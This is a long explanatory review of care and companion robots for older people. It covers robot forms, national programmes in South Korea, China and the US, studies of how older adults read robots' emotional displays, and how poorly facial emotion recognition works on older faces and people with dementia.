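# Care Robots for Older People: Emotional Abilities, Dignity and Acceptance

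## The robots, the people they serve and the basic terms

A care robot is a physical machine that helps care for older people. It may keep someone company, hold a conversation, give reminders, watch for falls, or help with washing, walking and getting out of bed. A companion robot is a care robot whose main purpose is company or comfort. Both terms exclude phone chatbots, which have no body, and the door sensors and smoke detectors that some local authorities fit in older people's homes. However, engineers often combine these sensors with a robot in one system.

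Many care robots appear to express feelings through a face, a voice or a coat of fur. A smaller number are also designed to detect what the person in front of them feels. Older people, families and care workers disagree about whether care robots should have either ability, and some of those who refuse a robot say they do so because it has no feelings.

### What the machines look like

Engineers tend to sort care technology by task. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories: socially assistive robots, which help through social contact alone; assistive robots, which help with moving, eating and hygiene; teleoperated robots, which a clinician or carer controls from a distance; service robots, which make deliveries and disinfect; and ambient systems of cameras, radar and pressure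 mats, which are not strictly robots. For questions about feeling, a robot's form matters at least as much as its task, and most of the robots an older person might meet take one of four forms.

Robotic pets were among the earliest companion robots to reach care homes. PARO, a Japanese robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, weighs a little under three kilograms and has touch sensors beneath its white fur. When someone strokes it, it moves its head and flippers, blinks and cries like a seal. Researchers have tried it more often than any other robot with people who have dementia. LOVOT, from the Japanese company Groove X, is not based on a real animal. It rolls on wheels, has large animated eyes and a warm body, and raises its stubby arms as a cue to pick it up. Neither robot uses words, which can be an advantage with people who have lost some of their language.

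Talking dolls and tabletop companions rely on speech. Hyodol, from a South Korean start-up of the same name, is a soft doll shaped like a small child. According to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, wrote the doll's character as a grandchild who loves the user unconditionally, and it asks the user to pat its head or hold its hand. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has almost nothing to cuddle. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* compares it to a small table lamp with an eyeless head that lights up and swivels. It conveys personality through its voice, its head movements and the way it starts conversations without waiting for a command.

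Humanoids have a head, a torso and arms. Pepper, made by the French company Aldebaran, stands about 1.2 metres tall on a wheeled base and has a tablet on its chest. NAO, from the same company, is 58 centimetres tall and walks on two legs. Care homes have mostly tried using humanoids to lead exercise classes, quizzes and games. Newer Chinese models are also meant to respond to people's feelings. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes Wukong, a small walking robot at Shenzhen Nursing Home that stays silent while a resident tells a story from her youth, then briefly summarises her feelings and offers some words of comfort. Humanoids are still rare in private homes, partly because one that trips can injure a frail person.

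Mobile helpers do physical work. A machine that moves someone from a bed to a wheelchair usually shows no feeling, and neither does an exoskeleton that supports weak legs. Stretch 4, a wheeled robot from the American company Hello Robot, is nearly as plain. People have compared it to a coat rack, though its screen shows a pair of googly eyes. In ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), it rolls out several times a day to prompt a 59-year-old man with dementia to eat, drink or exercise. Aaron Edsinger, the company's chief executive, defends the plain design by arguing that a human shape would set expectations too high. His argument implies that people judge what robots can do by how they look, and that a face may lead them to expect understanding.

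The four forms overlap. For example, the Shenzhen home also has a wheeled humanoid that folds clothes and tidies tables while chatting to residents, so a buyer who wants a robot only for chores may get one that also talks.

### Home, care home and dementia unit

A robot's manner can suit one setting and go wrong in another. A private home has no staff on site, and family or visiting carers may come only at long intervals. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that these homes also have the least technical help and often the noisiest rooms, which makes speech recognition less reliable. For someone who lives alone, the robot's voice may be the only one in the room for most of the day, so its tone affects their whole day. If it answers grief with a joke, nobody else is there to notice or correct it. However, the user can usually unplug the robot, which is the simplest remedy.

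A care home has staff, fixed routines and shared rooms, where other residents can hear how a robot addresses someone. Being called "Grandma" by a doll may feel affectionate in a private flat but embarrassing in a lounge. Staff can introduce the robot, explain it, or take it away when it annoys people. They are also users, and their interests differ from those of residents and relatives. Staff may value the time automation saves, while families may care more about human contact.

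A dementia unit is a ward or wing for people whose memory and judgement are failing. They may not follow long sentences, so tone, touch and movement convey more of the meaning. Some residents may mistake the robot for a living animal or child, which makes honesty a far more pressing concern than it is for a person who ordered the robot herself. A relative often has to give consent. When Momotaz Begum's robotics laboratory at the University of New Hampshire asked focus groups of older adults in memory care units which robot they would like as a companion at home, many chose pet-like designs, and participants commonly said that Stretch looked like a coat hanger. Begum has since concluded from experience with the robot that its appearance does not matter. Both findings can be true, because the focus groups could only give first impressions, which may change as people get used to a robot.

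### How a robot gets from sensing to showing

A robot that responds to feeling repeats a loop of four steps. Suppose a woman comes in from a funeral and sits down next to a companion robot. First, a camera records her face and posture, a microphone records her words and the pitch and pace of her voice, and touch sensors register whether she is holding the robot. Second, software infers her state from those signals. It may attach a label such as "sad" with a probability, or a language model may work from the transcript of her words without producing a label. Third, the system picks a response from a list a programmer wrote or generates one with a language model. Fourth, the robot expresses the response by slowing its voice, tilting its head, narrowing the eyes on its screen and speaking a sentence of condolence. Her reaction becomes the next input.

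Each step can fail separately, and an early failure affects the steps after it. If the robot misses the word "funeral" because a television is on, a well-written reply and a graceful tilt of the head will only make the mistake more noticeable.

Many machines respond to people without detecting their mood. One of the earliest lines Kim wrote for Hyodol greets a user who returns home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day". To play it, the doll needs only a sign that someone has come in, and the words are the same whether she is cheerful or in tears. PARO's response to stroking is similar, since it detects the touch of a hand but not the person's mood. Hyodol can also converse through ChatGPT, where the reply does depend on what the user says, so the same doll can respond in both ways within a minute.

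Conversely, a robot can read emotion without showing any. A community centre in Hefei, in eastern China, uses such a robot to screen older people's mental health. According to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026), it analyses facial expressions, eye features and small body movements, combines them with physiological signals and writes a report on the person's mental state. People who call a robot "emotional" may mean either ability, and evidence about one does little to settle questions about the other.

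Five terms keep these matters apart:

- Emotional expression is what a robot shows of feeling through face, voice, movement, touch or words, whether or not it feels anything.
- Emotion recognition is the inference of a person's emotional state from face, voice, body or words.
- Empathic behaviour is a fitting response to a person's apparent feeling, and the term makes no claim that the robot feels.
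- Felt empathy is actually sharing, or being moved by, another's feeling, as people can.
- Acceptance is a person's willingness to use a robot and continued use of it, which researchers measure in several ways that do not always agree.

By these definitions, Hyodol's greeting is emotional expression but not empathic behaviour, because it does not vary with the user's state. Wukong's words of comfort are empathic behaviour if they fit the story the woman has just told, even if the software uses only her words and not her face. The terms also apply to people. A nurse at the end of a double shift may say the right thing to a frightened resident while feeling very little, and most residents would still be glad of it.

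### Too few carers, and what governments are buying

The main reason officials give for funding these machines is a shortage of people to provide care. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted on average 5 paid long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over in 2023, across the 31 members with data. Norway had 13.0 and Greece 0.2. The average had not changed since 2013. Yet the need for care rises steeply at the oldest ages, and Colombo and Suzuki (2023) expected the share of people aged 80 and over in OECD countries to rise from 4.6 percent to 9.8 percent by 2050. By their estimate, meeting that need would take 13.5 million more care workers by 2040, an increase of 60 percent. Low pay, physical and mental strain and insecure contracts make recruitment hard, and the OECD projects that the working-age population of its members will shrink by 8 percent by 2060.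 Relatives already do much of the work. The OECD found that about one in eight people aged 50 and over give informal care, across 25 countries.

South Korea has gone furthest in putting companion robots into ordinary flats. About 42 percent of its households consist of one person, and in 2024 it recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths", in which someone dies alone and lies undiscovered for an extended time. Local governments give dolls and other devices to older people who live alone. The Hyodol company told AFP, in a report carried by Geo News, that about 14,500 of its dolls were in use by June 2026, in private hands, on loan from governments or in nursing homes. That same month, *7살 손주 '효돌이'로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, put the total at some 500 dolls across 185 local governments. That would be fewer than three dolls for each government, so the smaller figure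 may cover only part of the supply, but the larger one is the company's own claim. *'말벗 AI'에 의존하는 노인들* (구, 2026) reported that a rival plush doll, Chorongi, had reached 124 local governments. Even 14,500 dolls would be only about one for every 700 Koreans aged 65 or over.

South Korea's national health ministry presented a road map for AI in welfare and care on 6 October 2026. Its main justification is a possible shortage of 990,000 care workers by 2043 (Hwang, 2026, *Korea plans round-the-clock AI eldercare from 2028*). Trials in more than 400 households begin in 2027, with equipment including companion robots, smart diapers and fall sensors. South Korea is one of three countries where the number of care workers per 100 older people rose by more than one between 2013 and 2023, so its planners are responding more to a forecast than to a past decline.

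China's older population is larger and its programmes are more industrial. At the end of 2025 it had 323.38 million people aged 60 and over, 23 percent of the population, and China Daily puts the number of older people who can no longer look after themselves at nearly 35 million. To join a trial programme running from 2025 to 2027, a company must place at least 200 robots with 200 families, or at least 20 robots across 20 communities or nursing homes, for six months or longer (Cheng, 2025, *Elderly care gets robot trial boost*). A further plan, published on 23 November 2026, promotes service robots and exoskeletons in elder care (Global Times, 2026, *China unveils plan to boost childcare, elderly care services*). Shenzhen Nursing Home has had robots since 2019, but an analyst at the market research firm IDC told Li and colleagues that large-scale use of companion robots was still at an early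 stage.

In March 2026 Intuition Robotics announced that Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, would cover ElliQ in Washington State for eligible people who receive long-term care at home. A Washington DSHS publication describes such a device as providing suggestions, reminders and access to the community, through interaction that should feel "personalized and natural", with no promise of affection. In the company's own results from an earlier pilot in the state, 95 percent of participants reported reduced loneliness, but only 43 percent said they felt safer, less lonely and less anxious because of the robot. These results are hard to interpret, partly because the second question combines three feelings. Independent evidence may come from the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026), which was recruiting older adults in October for a study of ElliQ at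 home.

These programmes do not always supply what people ask for first. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey by an institute at Kyung Hee University in Seoul of 104 people aged 65 and over who live in the community. Demand was highest for emergency and safety functions, with checks during bathing and toilet use at 32.7 percent. Among 115 nursing-home workers, the most popular function was support for walking and preventing falls, at 39.1 percent, and the workers rated moving residents as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100. The questions concerned "physical AI", machines that sense and move, so the survey is weak evidence of how much people want company from a robot. Of the older group, 41.3 percent thought a robot would be hard to use, 31.7 percent disliked the idea of one touching their body, and 29.8 percent feared that fewer people would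 visit them. The machines they would most like to have, such as those that steady a person in the bathroom at night, must touch them, and are usually built without a face or any other way to reassure the person they hold.

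## Showing emotion: what a robot can display and how older people read it

Robots can show feeling with more than their faces. NAO's plastic face does not move and PARO does not speak, so their designers use other means. Older people, who often have weaker sight or hearing than the designers, then have to work out what the robot is showing.

### The channels

Robots can show expressions with motors that imitate facial muscles in a humanoid head, an animated face on a screen, or panels of small lights that form eyebrows and a mouth (Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues, 2025, *EmoACT*). If the face cannot move, designers often change the colour of the eyes. Some colours come from figures of speech. For example, a sad robot gets blue eyes because English speakers "feel blue". Eyes can affect people even without a colour code. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive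 robots*, most older adults liked the look of a small robot called Misty, and some mentioned its eyes in particular. One man felt uneasy about them when he was in a low mood and wanted to avoid eye contact, but he got used to them.

A robot can also show emotion with the rest of its body. *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots* (Consoli, Mattutino and colleagues, 2025) divides these signals into posture, movement and distance. The speed of a gesture matters as well as its shape. Earlier work with children and the NAO robot, summarised in the paper, suggests that lowering the head makes the robot seem sadder or angrier, while raising it makes the robot seem happier or prouder.

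A voice shows feeling through pitch, rhythm and emphasis. In *The Human Takes It All*, listeners found more humanlike synthetic voices less eerie and more likable. Words convey feeling most exactly, since "I'm sorry" leaves little doubt about which feeling the designer intended, but the listener has to hear them and understand the language.

According to *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, plush and warm bodies tend to support positive feelings, while hard or cold ones can seem uncanny. In one study it covers, older adults found hard plastic cold and not "friendly". Warmth and fur can make a robot pleasant to hold, but they are constant, so they don't show a change of feeling. A purr can signal a change because it can start when someone touches the robot and stop when they let go.

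Designers often combine channels, hoping that one will make up for another. But Corrao and colleagues warn that extra signals can obscure the emotion, as with a robotic cat described later in this section.

### Named emotions and points on a scale

Before a robot can show an emotion, its software has to represent one. The simpler method is a list of names. The designer picks a few emotions, often the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman called basic (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), and stores one or more animations under each. The animations are easy to test, because viewers either choose the right name or they don't. But a list has no halfway points, and it doesn't record that sadness is closer to boredom than to joy. *Data-driven emotional body language generation for social robotics* (2022) adds that hand-made animations are expensive, so there are few of them,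 and they may look repetitive over months of use.

The other method places each emotion on scales, usually valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited). The psychologist James Russell arranged named emotions in a circle on these two scales. Eight of them, in order around the circle, are happy, excited, tense, distressed, sad, bored, relaxed and content. Some systems add a scale for dominance.

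Software can also combine the methods. Corrao and colleagues' program for Pepper calculates an emotion as three numbers, then matches it to the closest of four named emotions. If none is close enough, Pepper stays neutral, so however fine the calculation, people see only five possible states.

Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *PAMoR*, use scales all the way through, on a humanoid called the Unitree G1, which has no face. Suppose an operator wants a sad handshake. Much of the work happens beforehand, when software measures thousands of recorded movements and scores each short piece:

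- Valence = arm spread + hip height + backward lean of the trunk
- Arousal = average speed + average acceleration of 14 points on the body

The program first puts the measures on a common scale, then rescales each total to run from −1 to +1. An open, upright body counts as pleasant and a folded one as unpleasant. The team acknowledges that the equal weights are a convention, because earlier research shows which cues matter but not how much each one matters.

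The operator types "handshake" and sets both numbers below zero. The program starts from random noise and turns it into 0.4 seconds of movement in ten steps. At each step, it adds up adjustments from three neural networks. One steers the movement towards a handshake, another towards a more folded posture, and the third towards slowness. This takes 0.078 seconds, so the next piece is ready before the current one ends. A separate controller moves the joints, and the robot extends its hand slowly, with its trunk bent and its arms close to its body. The system doesn't check whether the finished movement still has the intended values.

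Pan and colleagues tested whether people recognised the emotions by showing videos to twelve raters recruited at their university. Each video played beside a neutral version of the same action, and the raters ranked three of the eight words. Their first choice was right in 38 percent of trials, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The right word was among their three choices in 85 percent of trials, compared with 37.5 percent from guessing. In an earlier study of human actors' bodies, viewers were right 44 percent of the time. Neither study shows how well older people would recognise a robot's emotions.

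### Twenty care-home residents and NAO

Consoli and colleagues, at the universities of Turin and Bari, ran one of the few tests of emotional gestures with care-home residents. Using the list method, they added love, interest, disapproval, boredom and thoughtfulness to Ekman's six emotions. They made 13 animations, two each for happiness and love and one for each of the others. They adapted gestures from published collections to Italian habits and gave each emotion an eye colour, partly borrowed from the film *Inside Out*.

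*Through NAO's Emotions*, by Consoli, Mattutino and Gena, reports that the team had already shown early versions of the gestures to ten students and changed most of the gestures after feedback. Green eyes for disgust were a particular problem because many students took green as a sign of something positive. Ten more students then saw the improved gestures.

The residents were ten men and ten women aged 71 to 89, all able to look after themselves, though many had conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes or limited mobility. Each watched the animations alone with the experimenter, in shuffled order and without sound, and chose the emotion from a printed list. Nobody told them that some emotions came up twice.

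They gave the intended answer 188 times out of 260, or about 72 percent. (The paper's table gives 73.3 percent, which does not match its counts.) They were right most often about thoughtfulness and disapproval, at 95 percent each, followed by both versions of happiness and one version of love at 90 percent. Sadness, anger and fear were each at 85 percent. The rates were lower for interest (55 percent), disgust (50 percent), and surprise, boredom and the other version of love (40 percent each).

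Students scored 87 percent. The gap was statistically clear for only three gestures, boredom, interest and surprise, which is not enough to conclude that older people are generally poor at reading robots. The team suggests one possible explanation, that the main designer of the gestures was a university student whose idea of what interest looks like may have been closer to that of other students.

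Several features of the experiment limit how far the numbers go:

- With 20 people, each gesture rests on 20 answers. Eight correct answers give 40 percent, but the true rate among similar residents could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to about 60 percent.
- The list made the task easier. A resident at home has to come up with the word "fear" unaided, or more likely just forms an impression.
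- The silence made it harder. A real robot could gasp or sigh.
- The eye colours changed along with the gestures, so it is unclear how much of the 85 percent for sadness came from the body and how much from the eyes.
- The main statistical test treated the 260 answers as if 260 different people had given them. A resident with poor eyesight could get several wrong at once, so the test exaggerates how certain the difference between age groups is.

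The comparison with students has another weakness. The 2025 paper reports that 20 students judged 13 gestures each, but according to the earlier paper, the first ten saw a set of 15 and only the other ten saw the final gestures. The student total therefore either includes reactions to rougher versions or counts ten people as twenty. A group of 176 schoolchildren, who scored 69 percent, is even less comparable. *Children's Interpretation of Emotional Body Language Displayed by a Humanoid Robot* (Consoli, Mattutino and Gena, 2024) explains that whole classes took part together in a game and that the team recorded only combined answers.

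The experiment suggests that many older people can name the broad emotions a robot displays in a deliberate, full-body performance, but that they recognize subtler states much less reliably. It also gives designers a good reason to have older people help create the gestures.

### What a robotic cat can get across

Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026), in *What Does a Meow Mean?*, studied a machine with a much smaller repertoire. They added a collar with coloured lights and a small screen to the Joy For All cat, a furry mechanical pet from Ageless Innovation. The cat was meant to meow, purr and show icons, such as a pill for a medicine reminder.

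An early version went to four people connected with a senior care home in Cincinnati, including an informal carer. They took the flashing blue light, meant as a medicine reminder, for a sign of a medical emergency. The team changed some of the lights and replaced the synthetic meows with recordings of real cats.

The main experiment took place online with 315 adults over 65, whose median age was 70. Each person imagined nine situations at home, such as stroking the cat or asking where their glasses were, and was then shown the cat's response. Everyone saw the lights. One group also got sounds and icons, another only icons, and a third only sounds. Participants first described in their own words what the cat might be trying to communicate, and two coders sorted the answers. The table gives the percentage whose answers were correct or defensible.

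| Situation | Sounds and icons | Icons only | Sounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat invites play | 71 | 80 | 52 |
| Cat checks in | 40 | 55 | 22 |
| Medicine reminder | 62 | 85 | 41 |
| Reminder to drink | 47 | 67 | 20 |
| Person strokes cat | 83 | 79 | 88 |
| Person picks cat up | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Person asks about doorbell | 92 | 91 | 96 |
| Person asks about lost glasses | 48 | 52 | 24 |
| Cat needs charging | 79 | 70 | 49 |
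| Median | 62 | 70 | 41 |

Removing the sounds improved understanding overall. The meows seem to have made specific messages harder to understand, which is not surprising, since a real cat's meow doesn't convey instructions such as "take your pills".

Without any icon, 88 percent understood the purring, but 79 percent also understood the cat when they heard no purr and saw only a contented cat face. The situation probably explains much of this, since most people who imagine stroking a cat expect it to enjoy this. Designers can therefore put less information into a display that follows directly from something the person has just done than into one with no obvious cause.

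The designers meant the cat to say hello when people picked it up, but participants thought it was enjoying itself, and the researchers came to agree. The doorbell figures are very high only because the scoring was lenient. The cat was meant to show that it was checking, but people often thought it was telling them whether someone was at the door.

Participants went through the nine situations a second time without feedback. They got better at picking the intended meaning from six options, though those who had only sounds improved least. Their ratings of how much they liked the cat and how excited they were about having one averaged a lukewarm 5.9 out of 10. They had seen pictures on a screen but had not felt the cat's fur or purr, which may be a large part of what such a robot offers.

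### Animals, people and the uncanny valley

People expect little of a cat beyond reacting when they stroke it, making a noise now and then, and perhaps coming when it feels like it. They don't mind if it ignores a question about the weather, but a humanoid robot that responds to the same question with a blank look seems rude or broken. *Calm beats cute* brings together studies that link designs resembling soft, familiar animals with warmth and approachability, and warns that human-like designs can raise expectations beyond what the robot can do. This is consistent with Aaron Edsinger's argument for Stretch's plain body.

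An animal shape suits simple feelings but can express little else, which is why Chi and colleagues needed icons. They also suspect that a talking cat would disturb people. Animal gestures can be unclear too. In *Towards Senior-Robot Interaction*, Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) designed five gestures for a robot dog, all of which use a front leg. A slightly raised left paw is a request for attention, the same leg held forward means "go left", lifting it up and down means "waiting", and swinging it is an offer to shake hands. In simulation the robot succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on average, but that measures its balance and leg movement. The team left tests with older people for later, and people could easily confuse an invitation to shake hands with a direction. A study summarised in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* found that some older people and carers also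 worry that a pet-like robot may look childish or carry a stigma.

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the likeness is almost complete. Liking then drops sharply and recovers only when the likeness is full. He called this drop the uncanny valley. A common explanation is mismatched features, and *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* gives the example of real-looking eyes in an artificial face. Another is uncertainty about whether the thing is a person. An experiment in *Understanding the Uncanny*, which used pictures of 60 robots and humans and had 72 participants, found that both odd features and an unclear category provoked aversion.

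Much of this evidence comes from younger adults. For example, the 2024 experiment in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (2026) had 33 participants aged 18 to 39, and the researchers did not recruit anyone with a strong psychological resistance to humanoid robots. This sample is reasonable for testing a theory of perception, but it leaves out some of the people a care home most needs to know about.

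Studies disagree on whether older people experience the uncanny valley. Tu, Chien and colleagues (2019), in *THE UNCANNY VALLEY REVISITED*, showed pictures of 84 robots to 255 adults. Younger and middle-aged participants showed the effect. The 88 participants aged 60 to 87 did not, and they preferred human-like robots for both company and service. Huang, Nakashima and colleagues, in *Genders of Participants and Robots Modulate Uncanny Valley Effect in Older Adults*, used faces that blended gradually from human to robot and found that the effect in older adults depended on the gender of both the viewer and the robot.

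By contrast, *Exploring fear in human-robot interaction* (2025), a review of 49 studies with 6,670 older people, found that participants aged 76 to 85 reported uncanny discomfort most. Blinking, gesturing and artificial voices put some people off. But the review's examples include NAO and Pepper, neither of which could pass for a human, so some of the discomfort classed as uncanny may be ordinary unease about a strange talking machine. Most of the studies also measured fear indirectly, through withdrawal, interviews or general attitude questionnaires.

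Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between a photograph, which cannot show a mistimed blink, and a machine that moves and speaks. The evidence does not yet justify assuming that older people are either immune or especially prone to the uncanny valley, so a care home would do better to let residents meet a moving robot before buying one. This applies to animal robots as well. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, one respondent thought PARO might be uncanny because it resembles a real pet.

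### Sad or bored?

Suppose a woman tells her robot that her sister has died. Its designers want it to match her mood, so it lowers its head, folds in its arms and slows down, but she thinks it is bored.

Designers build some robots to match users' moods. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) studies a NAO robot whose side of the conversation follows the user's emotion. Corrao and colleagues' program can have a similar effect because it treats a user's sadness, even grief, as poor feedback on the robot. If the user looks sad while watching Pepper, the software lowers its estimate of the impression Pepper is making, which pushes the emotion Pepper shows in a negative direction.

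Sadness and boredom are easy to confuse because both are unpleasant and low in energy, which puts them next to each other on Russell's circle. When Pan and colleagues' raters chose a wrong word, it was usually close to the right one. Their answers averaged 1.48 places from the intended emotion, against 2.29 for guessing. The team finds this encouraging because viewers get the direction right and miss only the degree. Its scoring treats an error of one place as a ninth as serious as an error of three. That is sensible for a robot on a stage, but a bereaved woman who sees boredom where the robot meant sadness may feel insulted instead of comforted.

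Corrao and colleagues met the same difficulty with Pepper. They made five sad animations and asked 73 people online to choose from seven words to describe each one. For two of the animations, 45 and 49 people chose sadness. For the other three, only 15, 6 and 14 did, and "neutral" was the most common answer, tied in one case with surprise. Boredom was not on the list, so anyone who thought the robot looked bored had to choose something else.

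In the Turin and Bari experiment, by contrast, 17 of the 20 residents recognised NAO's sadness, even though boredom was among the options. But they were watching a performance meant only to show an emotion, with coloured eyes as an extra cue. During a conversation, a robot's sadness is likely to be less obvious, and the listener has other things to attend to.

The case also tests the definition of emotional expression. The sensible way to decide which emotion the robot has shown is to find out how the people who will live with it usually read the display in that situation. If most of them see boredom, the robot is expressing boredom, whatever its programmers called the file. Its behaviour is then not empathic either, because boredom is not a fitting response to her loss.

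Timing may help, as it did for the cat, because a lowered head is easier to understand straight after bad news than ten minutes later. Designers could also have the robot show attention instead of matching her sadness, but only 11 of the 20 residents recognised NAO's gesture for interest. The safest remedy is probably for the robot to say a short sentence, such as "I'm so sorry about your sister", so that she knows how to interpret the posture. If she can no longer follow speech, a response to her touch is less likely to mislead her than a drooping head.

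## Reading emotion: how well machines recognise what older people feel

Before a robot can lower its head at the right moment, its software has to work out what the person feels, which it can do from their face, tone of voice and words. Of these three methods, researchers have tested reading faces most thoroughly on older people. The results are poor enough that anyone buying a robot with a camera for a care home should know about them.

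### From a face to one of seven words

Facial expression recognition assigns a label to a picture of a face. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment*, describe the steps in unusual detail. They filmed 60 people watching short video clips at a medical centre in Taiwan and ran the frames, 30 per second of footage, through one program.

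The software first finds the face. It marks 468 points on it, keeps 68 of them, and uses points such as the chin and the corners of the eyes to work out how far the head has turned. If the angle is too great, it straightens the picture. Then it shrinks the face to a grey image of 48 by 48 pixels.

Next, a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled photographs rather than programming it to look for signs such as raised lip corners. During training, the network adjusts itself until the right label is easy to calculate from the features. Some features may track the lip corners, but others may track something useless, such as the lighting common in photographs of happy people.

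The last layer of the network makes the choice. It weighs the features and adds them up into one score, *z*, for each of seven labels: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad and surprised. A formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

p(label) = e^z(label) ÷ (the sum of e^z over all seven labels)

Suppose a woman's face scores 2 for sad, 1.5 for neutral, 1 for angry and 0 for everything else. The formula gives 40 percent sad, 24 percent neutral, 15 percent angry and about 5 percent for each of the others. A simple system would report "sad". Yang and colleagues' system would discard the frame as "uncertain" because no label reaches 60 percent. It also films each person's resting face for five seconds at the start, and records a response only when the face has differed from that baseline for more than two seconds. These are sensible precautions, and a buyer can ask whether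 a particular robot takes them.

### What the labels leave out

The percentages reflect uncertainty about which single label fits a face, though they are easily misread as a mixture of feelings. A score of 40 percent sad and 24 percent neutral does not mean that the person is mostly sad and partly calm. A widow who laughs at her wedding photograph and then wipes her eyes feels two things at once, and the list has no label for that. It also has no label for grief, which can look like sadness, anger or nothing much, or for shame, which may make her turn away so that the software never detects her face.

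Pain is probably the most serious omission for a care home. If a resident winces when a carer lifts her arm, the software will choose the closest of its seven labels, so researchers build separate systems for pain. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a review, lists many systems developed on videos of the same 25 people with shoulder pain, with accuracies from 75 to 96 percent. A study of 1,189 surgical patients, which tested its system on outside data, reached 53 percent. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some systems only detect whether pain is present and others grade it, but results often fall when software is used on people it was not developed on.

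Illness can also change the face. According to *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, up to 92 percent of people with Parkinson's show reduced facial expression, sometimes years before diagnosis. *Motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease* reports that patients often struggle to start an expression that matches what they feel. A man with Parkinson's who is delighted by his grandson's visit may look blank, and the software can analyse only his blank face. A stroke can pull down one side of the mouth. Programs that screen for stroke measure this lopsidedness, but an emotion classifier has no label for it and may treat the drooping corner as a sign of sadness.

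Emotion is harder to recognise in people with dementia, because the condition affects both their facial expressions and their understanding of what is happening. Yang and colleagues compared 20 people with healthy cognition, 20 with mild cognitive impairment (measurable decline that falls short of dementia) and 20 with dementia. During a cheerful 14-second clip, the software detected a positive expression in 13 of the healthy group, 4 of those with mild cognitive impairment and none of those with dementia. During a sad clip, it detected a negative expression in 12 of the healthy group and 1 person in each of the other two groups.

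The team hopes to use such differences to help assess cognition. *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia* tests the same idea with 64 people, and its system distinguished dementia from healthy ageing with 73.6 percent accuracy. These findings are a problem for companion robots, because a robot's camera would have found no cheerful expression to respond to in any of the 20 people with dementia. Some may have enjoyed the clip without showing it and others may not have followed it, but a video of their faces cannot show which. Reading emotion would also be harder in a dementia unit, because Yang and colleagues excluded people over 75, people with Parkinson's, people with facial paralysis after a stroke, and people on psychiatric medicines that could substantially affect facial expression.

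### Five networks and 171 faces

Machines also have trouble recognising emotion in healthy older faces. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five freely available models on FACES, a collection of 2,052 studio photographs from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The photographs show 171 young (19 to 31), middle-aged (39 to 55) and older (69 to 80) adults, who each posed six expressions twice under the same lighting.

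The five models combine three network designs with two training collections, RAF-DB and AffectNet, both made up of photographs from the internet. Two of the designs had a separate version trained on each collection, so Wang could tell whether a weakness came from the design or from the training pictures.

Every model was less accurate on older faces. The best model's accuracy fell from 92.0 percent on young faces to 78.2 percent on older ones, and the weakest model's fell from 61.5 to 46.8 percent. The drops ranged from 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points, and accuracy on middle-aged faces was always between that on young and older faces.

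People also find older faces harder to read. When 154 raters of different ages judged the same photographs, they chose the intended expression 85 percent of the time for young faces and 76 percent for older ones, a loss of 8.6 points before rounding. Older raters had no advantage with faces of their own age. The results for separate expressions differ from the overall figures, which suggest that the software copes with age only a little worse than people do. The table shows how many percentage points each group lost between young and older faces, to the nearest whole point. "Surprised" was not an option for the raters, so Wang ignored that label here, which shifts the models' totals slightly.

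| Expression | People | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11 | 61 | 10 |
| Happiness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sadness | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| Anger | 11 | gained 2 | 19 |
| Fear | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| Disgust | 13 | 1 | 31 |
| All | 9 | 12 | 16 |

The two models trained on AffectNet recognised more than 90 percent of young neutral faces but only about 30 percent of older ones. They labelled 62 percent of the older neutral faces sad or angry. This probably also explains their small gain on anger, since a model that labels many older faces angry will catch most of the truly angry ones. The RAF-DB models recognised older neutral faces much better, but they missed fear, disgust and anger.

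The AffectNet pattern worries me more in homes than in laboratories, because people at home spend most of the day with their faces at rest.

 The mistake is also hard to spot from outside, because a person at rest gives an onlooker little to check the label against.

The RAF-DB models became overconfident as faces got older. Their confidence scores overstated how often they were right, so a 60 percent cut-off like Yang and colleagues' would give less protection with older users. The models were also very sensitive to cropping. When Wang left a wider margin around the face, their accuracy on young faces fell by 26 to 44 points, and two of them stopped recognising happiness.

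### Where the gap comes from

Wang separated the part of the gap that comes from the faces from the part that comes from the models. To measure the first, Wang used a simple classifier based only on the positions of points on the face, measured as shifts from the same person's neutral photograph. Even without skin texture, its accuracy fell from 87.1 percent on young faces to 78.8 percent on older ones, close to the drop among human raters. Older people also tended to differ more from one another in how they posed anger, fear and happiness, though the evidence for this is weaker.

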